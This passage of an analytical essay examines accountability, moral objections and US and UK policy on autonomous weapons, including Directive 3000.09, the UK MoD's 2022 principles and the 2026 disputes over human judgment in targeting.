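Lucas wrote his rules mainly with such people in mind. He taught philosophy at the Naval Postgraduate School and held a chair in ethics at the US Naval Academy, and was emeritus at both by the time he and Sparrow wrote *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (2016). He would hold machines to a version of Arkin's standard, with benchmarks for human performance set in advance. Under his rules, developers who test rigorously and in good faith have exercised due care. Those who skip the tests or falsify the results could face prosecution for criminal negligence or war crimes. Everyone involved, including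 procurement officials, would attend a seminar of at least eight hours on the rules and sign a copy of them, which would make it much harder for anyone to claim later that they didn't know what to check.

Lucas presents these as "soft law", meaning agreed standards rather than a treaty. His proposal on war crimes goes beyond present law because, as Crootof explains in *War Torts*, ordinary negligence is not enough for a war crime. An engineer who never thought of luggage was not reckless, though one who faked the results might have been. Under national law, however, military courts can punish neglect of duty and civilian courts can punish negligent killing. Eason expects manufacturers to refuse the contracts rather than accept full liability.

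Hundreds of people may also each have a small part in a mistake. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, sees this as a strength of armed forces, because the chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a US defence studies centre, attributes any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions rather than to the technology. Both accounts of what an armed force could do are plausible, but they are weaker evidence of what it will do.

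Eason's examples show that when human error kills civilians, the families tend to receive compensation but nobody is prosecuted. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon blamed human error, faulty computers and a breakdown in communications, and an investigation also criticised the commanding general's lack of guidance. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members and families received $6,000 each, but nobody faced criminal charges. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States eventually paid the families $61.8 million, again without any prosecution.

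Eason uses these cases to argue that mistakes by machines would be nothing new. The cases do show that critics shouldn't compare autonomous weapons with a world in which someone always goes to prison for civilian deaths. But they give little support to the claim that commanders answer for the result, if answering means more than a reprimand and a payment. R. Ryan Bell, an army colonel who wrote *Navigating the Minefield* (2025) as a fellow of the US Army War College, worries that uncertainty about whether to blame the programmer, the commander or the manufacturer will weaken the law as a deterrent.

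**Nobody could have foreseen the fault.** The drone passed every reasonable test, including tests on buses with luggage, and failed because of a combination of glare and dust that no competent engineer would have thought to try. Lucas would treat this as product liability, with full and fair compensation for the victims and no criminal charge.

Whether this is a responsibility gap depends on whether the harm was wrongful. If a shell with an undetectable crack falls short and hits a school, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, so one strange failure in thousands of flights would not prove his point. An unforeseen failure also excuses only the first attack on a bus, because the armed force then knows about the glare and dust. If it keeps flying the drone in those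 conditions without a fix, the commander who knew they were unsuitable is responsible for the next attack.

Crootof proposes making states liable for serious violations through "war torts", modelled on the civil law under which people sue for damages. This would help most with negligent testing, which is clearly wrong but may not be a crime. It wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who thinks we owe it to the dead that a person take moral responsibility for their deaths.

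### The girl with the goats

The other half of step 3 is the claim that choices made beforehand involve enough judgment. An experience Scharre had as a Ranger makes this harder to accept. Stanford News reports that his team was looking for Taliban fighters near the Afghanistan-Pakistan border when a girl of five or six began circling their position with a herd of goats. The soldiers realised she was reporting their location to the Taliban by radio. Scharre says the rules of war would have let them shoot her, but they never considered it an option, because it would have been wrong.

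The law is somewhat less clear than Scharre suggests. Lawyers would probably call the girl a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, who loses her protection from attack while she does so. The treaties set no minimum age for this, but some lawyers think necessity would still forbid killing a child whom soldiers could easily catch. Scharre's moral point doesn't depend on the answer, because the law may permit acts that a decent person would refuse to commit.

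Scharre believes that a robot programmed to follow the rules of war would have fired. But the law at most permits soldiers to shoot such a girl and never requires it, so a commander could forbid the machine to attack children, or anyone without a visible weapon. Armed forces often give their soldiers orders that are stricter than the law.

His harder question is how anyone would write down all such exceptions in advance. A ban on shooting young children would protect this girl, but not a frightened boy of 15 whom the Taliban have forced to carry the radio. The Rangers needed no rule about goats or radios, because they could see the situation and knew what it would mean to kill her.

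One option is to program the machine to request human instructions. In *Automated warfare*, Lucas imagines an underwater vehicle tracking a foreign submarine that flees into a protected marine sanctuary. A human captain would have orders to contact headquarters before following, and Lucas says engineers could easily program the vehicle to do the same. This is a good example of exercising judgment in advance, but the sanctuary's boundary is marked on a chart. A machine watching the girl would first have to recognise that the situation called for human judgment, and it would need a working radio link.

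The story is therefore stronger evidence against autonomous weapons that target people than against ones that target radars or submarines, where a commander can foresee most of the moral questions. The soldiers in the story also behaved well, whereas at Haditha, which Eason mentions, US Marines massacred Iraqi civilians. A machine that merely complied with the law would have done better there.

Bell wants "meaningful human control", with operators who understand the situation, can interpret what the system is doing and can intervene. Controls should tighten as autonomy increases. Yet he would allow limited autonomous responses when communications fail, under strict conditions programmed beforehand, so even he accepts that some judgments can be made in advance.

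### Killing for the right reasons

In an interview with UNSW (2022), Baker distinguishes worries about the consequences of autonomous weapons from the view that letting a machine choose to kill a human being is wrong in itself. Better testing does not answer the second objection, which divides ethicists who teach at military institutions. Lucas regards it as largely beside the point. He thinks machines need to be safe, reliable and lawful, but not ethical. He holds that using a machine is morally required where it would both reduce the risk to soldiers and comply better with the law. Even so, he insists that nobody may delegate the decision to attack *solely* to a machine without human oversight, a principle he credits to a campaigner for a ban.

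Bradley Strawser, who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, has supplied arguments to both sides. Lucas's rule that armed forces must spare their own people unnecessary risk comes from Strawser's earlier defence of drones. But *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) raises two objections to autonomous weapons that could apply even to reliable ones.

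They first argue that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules will lack it. This was more persuasive when programmers wrote a machine's instructions by hand. An AI trained on examples isn't following a list that anyone wrote, and its verdicts can be tested against those of a wise officer. The objection still has some force on questions such as proportionality, where there are no agreed answers to test against.

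Their other objection is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even if it attacks exactly the right targets. They imagine a racist who joins the army to kill members of a certain ethnic group, but who kills only lawful targets. Most people feel that something is wrong with sending him to fight, and feel much the same about a sociopath who follows orders perfectly but doesn't care that his targets are human. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath, since moral considerations don't move it at all. The three philosophers think this objection could be outweighed if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

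Michael Robillard replies in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. On his view, a machine carries out conditional orders that people gave it earlier and makes no decision of its own, so the reasons that matter are those people's reasons. This is probably the best answer for a weapon such as the Phalanx gun, whose criteria people set. It is less convincing for a system with criteria that emerged from training and that nobody can fully state.

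In a later paper with Michael Skerker, who teaches ethics at the US Naval Academy, Purves and Jenkins conceded another difficulty with their objection. A machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either, so if most soldiers kill out of hatred, the objection would favour replacing them with machines. The three proposed a different objection instead.

### What combatants owe one another

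Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020) begin *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* with the question of why soldiers may kill one another. Everyone ordinarily has a right not to be killed. On their account, soldiers on each side give up part of that right to soldiers on the other, so that both can defend their countries. They accept these terms implicitly by joining an armed force. Soldiers keep the rest of their rights, so the enemy may not torture them or kill them after they surrender.

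They argue that you can give up a right in this way only to someone who has duties and understands them. In their view, a machine cannot grasp why killing is serious because it doesn't know what it is to have a life and lose it. Soldiers have therefore given machines no permission to kill them. An enemy officer can't pass his own permission on to a machine, just as an accountant whose client lets him see her financial papers can't send them to another firm without her agreement. On this account, a soldier wounded by another soldier has no right to resent it, but one wounded by an autonomous weapon may resent the officer who sent it.

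This helps explain why O'Connell and the Red Cross think something is wrong with killing by machine even when the machine makes no mistakes. It also gives us another way to see Baker's dogs, because the three philosophers say that an army of trained dogs would wrong its enemies too. Not everyone will share the intuition behind the argument. One of the three admits in a footnote that he doesn't find being killed by a robot more disturbing than being killed by a terrorist.

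The best reply is a dilemma that Skerker and his colleagues discuss themselves. A weapon too simple to follow the moral rules of war is only a tool, and the officer who uses it does the killing. If a weapon is sophisticated enough to follow those rules, perhaps it is a moral agent after all, and soldiers could give it permission. They accept the first half of the dilemma, which probably exempts the Phalanx, the Harpy and most other autonomous weapons now in service from their objection.

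They reject the second half by separating three kinds of mistake. A soldier may get the facts wrong, such as by mistaking a camera for a gun. He may know what to do but do it badly, for instance by reacting too slowly. Or he may have all the facts but misjudge what is right. A machine could outperform soldiers overall by making fewer mistakes of the first two kinds, even if it didn't understand morality at all. It would be advanced enough to do the targeting itself but would still have no permission to kill.

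This answers the dilemma, but oddly it means that an officer who may use a crude weapon loses that permission when engineers improve the software, even if the new version is better at recognising surrender. Jenkins and Purves had argued in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that there is no real difference in respect between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. To defend the difference they now see, they need to say when a tool starts doing the targeting itself, which is close to the question Eason puts to every critic. They also leave open whether the wrong they describe outweighs the lives such a weapon might save.

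## How the Pentagon and the UK Ministry of Defence wrote the argument into policy

Step 4 of the argument is that defence institutions can test weapons, review their legality and discipline their own people well enough for commanders to use autonomy lawfully. The Pentagon and the British Ministry of Defence have both promised roughly this in written rules. Such rules are weak evidence for step 4 unless officials apply them and keep them when they become inconvenient.

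### The Defense Innovation Board's principles

The Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for military AI. The board consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. Retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists attended its roundtables. The board also tested the principles in a tabletop exercise and in a classified "red team" session, where participants look for weaknesses.

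The board's claim that existing rules "can apply" to new technologies supports step 1, but the claim is modest because a rule can apply to a weapon without giving a clear answer about it. Where no specific rule exists, the board relies on general principles such as distinction. If engineers added AI to a weapon, lawyers would review it like any other weapon.

The board proposed five principles for military AI. "Responsible" means that people exercise appropriate levels of judgment and answer for what the AI does. "Equitable" means avoiding unintended bias that could harm people. "Traceable" means that technical experts understand the system and can audit it. "Reliable" means that the system has a well-defined domain of use and is tested within that domain throughout its life. "Governable" means that it can detect and avoid unintended harm, and can be shut down if it doesn't behave as intended.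 The board admits that no organisation can claim to have solved all the problems these principles raise.

Its best evidence that the Pentagon could live up to them is the US Navy's record with nuclear reactors. Nuclear-powered warships had travelled more than 162 million miles without a reactor accident that damaged human health or marine life, which shows that an armed force can run dangerous and complicated machinery safely for decades. But a reactor does much the same job every day, while an autonomous weapon faces an enemy who is trying to fool it, often in places its designers did not plan for.

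### What the Pentagon changed

The Pentagon adopted the five principles in February 2020. It kept the headings but changed some of the content, and it replaced the board's "should" with a firmer "will".

| Principle | Board's proposal, 2019 | Pentagon's version, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible | People remain responsible for development, deployment, use and outcomes | Personnel remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
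| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Minimise unintended bias |
| Governable | "Human or automated" shutdown of systems that show unintended escalatory or other behaviour | Ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour |

Dropping "outcomes" affects step 3, under which the commander answers for the result. It may make little difference in most cases, since someone responsible for driving a car is normally responsible for what it hits. But it could matter when the weapon was used carefully and the outcome was terrible, as with the drone that misidentified a bus as a rocket launcher because of glare and dust.

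The board wrote that shutdown could be "human *or* automated", while the Pentagon's version does not specify who or what does it. If the enemy has jammed a drone's radio link, a button in an operations room is useless and the drone has to switch itself off, for example by crashing into an empty field when it leaves its assigned area. However, a designer could have satisfied the board's version with the button alone.

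The loss of "escalatory" may be more important, because the word was the only reference in the five principles to the danger that a weapon could start or widen a war. The rules of conduct in war don't address that danger.

### Directive 3000.09

The principles apply to all of the Pentagon's AI, from payroll software to drones. Its rules for weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". Liang notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

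The requirements for training and testing are more concrete. According to the Congressional Research Service, operators and commanders need training in what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input from an operator. This would rule out O'Connell's imaginary weapon that roams from ISIS fighters in one country to protesters in another, provided the software actually keeps it within those limits.

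Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the ordinary legal review.

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences such as the Phalanx gun. The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, as long as they target equipment and not people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop a lethal version of Spot, the robot dog.

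In 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, the directive's most demanding safeguard. Perhaps the armed forces were cautious and built only exempt weapons. They may also have avoided promising projects because they wrongly thought the directive banned them. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that one aim was to make sure people inside the Pentagon understood what the directive says. Either way, step 4 needs evidence such as a dangerous weapon that the review had stopped, and nobody could point to one.

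Horowitz also said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", and called the revision "not a major policy change". Lauren Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, found that the revision clarified the 2012 rules more than it changed them. The directive sets out procedures and does not limit how autonomous a weapon that passes them may be.

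### The British limit

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible", also has five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They overlap heavily with the American ones. The main addition is human-centricity, which requires officials to consider a system's good and bad effects on people over its whole life. The British responsibility principle also calls for accountability for *outcomes*, the word the Pentagon had removed two years earlier.

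Annex C of the statement goes further than the American directive, at least on paper. It rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but says this involvement may be live supervision or parameters people set in advance.

The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound (about 1.7 kilometres a second). At that speed, a missile detected 30 kilometres away would arrive in about 18 seconds. The ministry says the ship's defences may have to open fire faster than a person could react. The crew could instead set the limits of an automatic mode beforehand, such as which part of the sky it covers, as with the Phalanx gun.

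This is a sensible use of autonomy, and hardly anyone wants to ban it. But suppose an officer sends a Harpy-like drone to search a 50-kilometre square for two hours and attack one type of radar. The drone could also pass the British test because the officer set its parameters in advance, even though nobody supervises it or knows which radar it will hit.

The limit clearly excludes a weapon released with no restriction on area, time or target. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, and using it would usually be unlawful anyway. The limit could also exclude much more, because "context-appropriate" might require live supervision of any weapon that searches for human targets in a city. Annex C gives no test for what is context-appropriate, so the ministry decides this itself. In practice, the British prohibition may work much like the American requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

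The ministry had a panel of outside experts to advise it on general principles of AI ethics, but officials settled the most disputed question, the policy on lethal autonomous weapons, without the panel.

### Putting the British principles into practice

In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined in early 2024, having argued that a fixed definition could soon become outdated. That worry is reasonable, but the government also says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any, and without a definition nobody outside the ministry can check that assurance against a particular drone.

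The reply also said that detailed instructions on AI were on the way. The ministry published them in November 2024 as JSP 936, which sets rules on "dependable" AI for the whole of British defence. This mattered because project teams can't do much with a word such as "human-centricity". JSP 936 turns the principles into duties for the people who plan, build, test and use AI systems. It also relies on senior officers in the main defence organisations, who are responsible for ensuring that their organisation follows the principles.

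In 2025 the ministry published a report from these officers. The report is evidence that the British principles have created jobs and paperwork, as the American ones did when the Pentagon wrote them into Directive 3000.09. Officers who report on their own organisations are a weaker check than an independent auditor, but they can see secret programmes that few auditors could. The most useful evidence for step 4 would be a case in which one of these officers delayed or cancelled a weapon that a commander wanted.

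### Weapons reviews when the software changes

Both countries rely heavily on weapons reviews. Article 36 requires Britain to carry them out, while the United States does so under its own policy. Under the article, British military lawyers must determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". No international body checks the results, and states don't have to publish them.

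Legal review suits a rifle well because the rifle will behave the same way months after the lawyers examine it, but software may not. Suppose the lawyers approve a drone that recognises tanks, and the enemy then starts covering its tanks with branches. Engineers retrain the software on pictures of camouflaged tanks and send the new version to the front within a week. The drone now finds the tanks but also attacks hay wagons, so it is in a sense a different weapon from the one the lawyers approved.

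Directive 3000.09 partly deals with this by requiring new tests when a system changes, including through machine learning. But good tests take time. To be as safe on a highway as in the desert, the drone in the earlier example could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 18,000. If that were its true error rate, the chance of testing it on *n* civilian vehicles without a mistake would be (1 − 1/18,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 54,000. Testers would therefore have to show it about 54,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm to be 95% confident that it meets the standard.

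Testers could do this quickly with recorded or simulated pictures, but the results would be reliable only if the pictures closely resembled the actual highway. They would also have to repeat the tests after each significant update, because retraining can create new mistakes while it fixes old ones. An armed force that updates its drones every week will be tempted to call most updates minor to avoid repeating the tests.

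Lawyers could make this easier by approving a range of changes in advance and requiring a full review for anything outside it, such as a new type of target. Commanders could also limit newly updated weapons to areas with few civilians. The safest option is to stop the software from learning in the field, which would at least prevent anyone from using an untested version.

### "Any lawful use"

The American rules described so far are all policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite. In a new AI strategy issued in January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

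Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had safeguards against their use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. It rejected contract changes that would have removed these safeguards, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that a government can't let a company whose software it depends on in a war decide which lawful attacks to permit, and voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. But the clause also lets the Pentagon use the models for anything lawful, and the laws of war don't require a person to make each targeting decision. Much of the protection for human judgment therefore comes from Directive 3000.09.

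### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI throughout national security.

Parts of the memorandum fit the older principles. It requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also bars companies from having the power to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, leaving that power with the government.

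The memorandum's omissions are more worrying for step 4. It never mentions human judgment over the use of force. It does hold commanders accountable, but the duties it lists for them concern free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, not the killing of civilians abroad. It covers the laws of war only through a general requirement to follow applicable law. The new directive may still require human judgment, but the memorandum wouldn't stop the Pentagon from weakening that requirement.

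Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced the role of commanders and operators. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that he credited the existing directive with making sure that weapons stay within a geographical area, can be stopped and resist enemy manipulation. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The risk of friendly fire gives the armed forces a selfish reason to keep tests strict, and that reason may be a better protection than just war principles.

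An update could also make the rules stricter, for instance by adopting the CSIS proposal to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. This would close a gap, because an operator who approves every target a program suggests, one every 20 seconds, may exercise very little judgment.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of 5 December 2026, no public source shows that the Pentagon has issued the update, though it may have done so without announcing it. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but doesn't require a public announcement.

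Public sources also don't establish whether the 2020 principles are still in force. They probably still apply to weapons, because the 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them, and Trump's memorandum doesn't mention repealing them. But the memorandum requires agencies to bring all their relevant policies into line with it, and those could eventually include the principles.

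Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners set deadlines for it two months after the proposal and want it to begin operating by October 2027.

### Writing human judgment into law

Congress could make the rules harder to change by putting them in a statute. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added text that would do this to its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang reports that the text would require appropriate levels of human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It is largely based on a bill by two Democrats, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

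The text is more specific than the directive. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way for people to intervene or stop them, and keep records of how they selected their targets. These records would help investigators determine why a drone hit a bus, for example, and therefore whom to blame. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses, much as airlines do. The text would also prohibit using autonomy or AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

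The requirement to allow supervision could be hard to meet with the undersea submarine hunter, because radio signals barely penetrate seawater. How hard would depend largely on whether supervision has to be possible throughout the mission or only when the vehicle surfaces. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it didn't mean to stop autonomous weapons in general.

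The committee wants the Pentagon's independent testing office to make sure that these weapons work against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The House version is weaker. It directs the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department. The House passed it by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. A week earlier, a Senate vote to take up its own bill fell short of the required three-fifths, with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Lee reports that Democrats blocked the bill because of the war in Iran, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support the rules on autonomous weapons have.

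By early October the House and Senate were trying to reconcile their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, no public source shows whether the Senate committee's text survived. Unless that text becomes law, the American requirement for human judgment remains a policy that a future defence secretary can remove.
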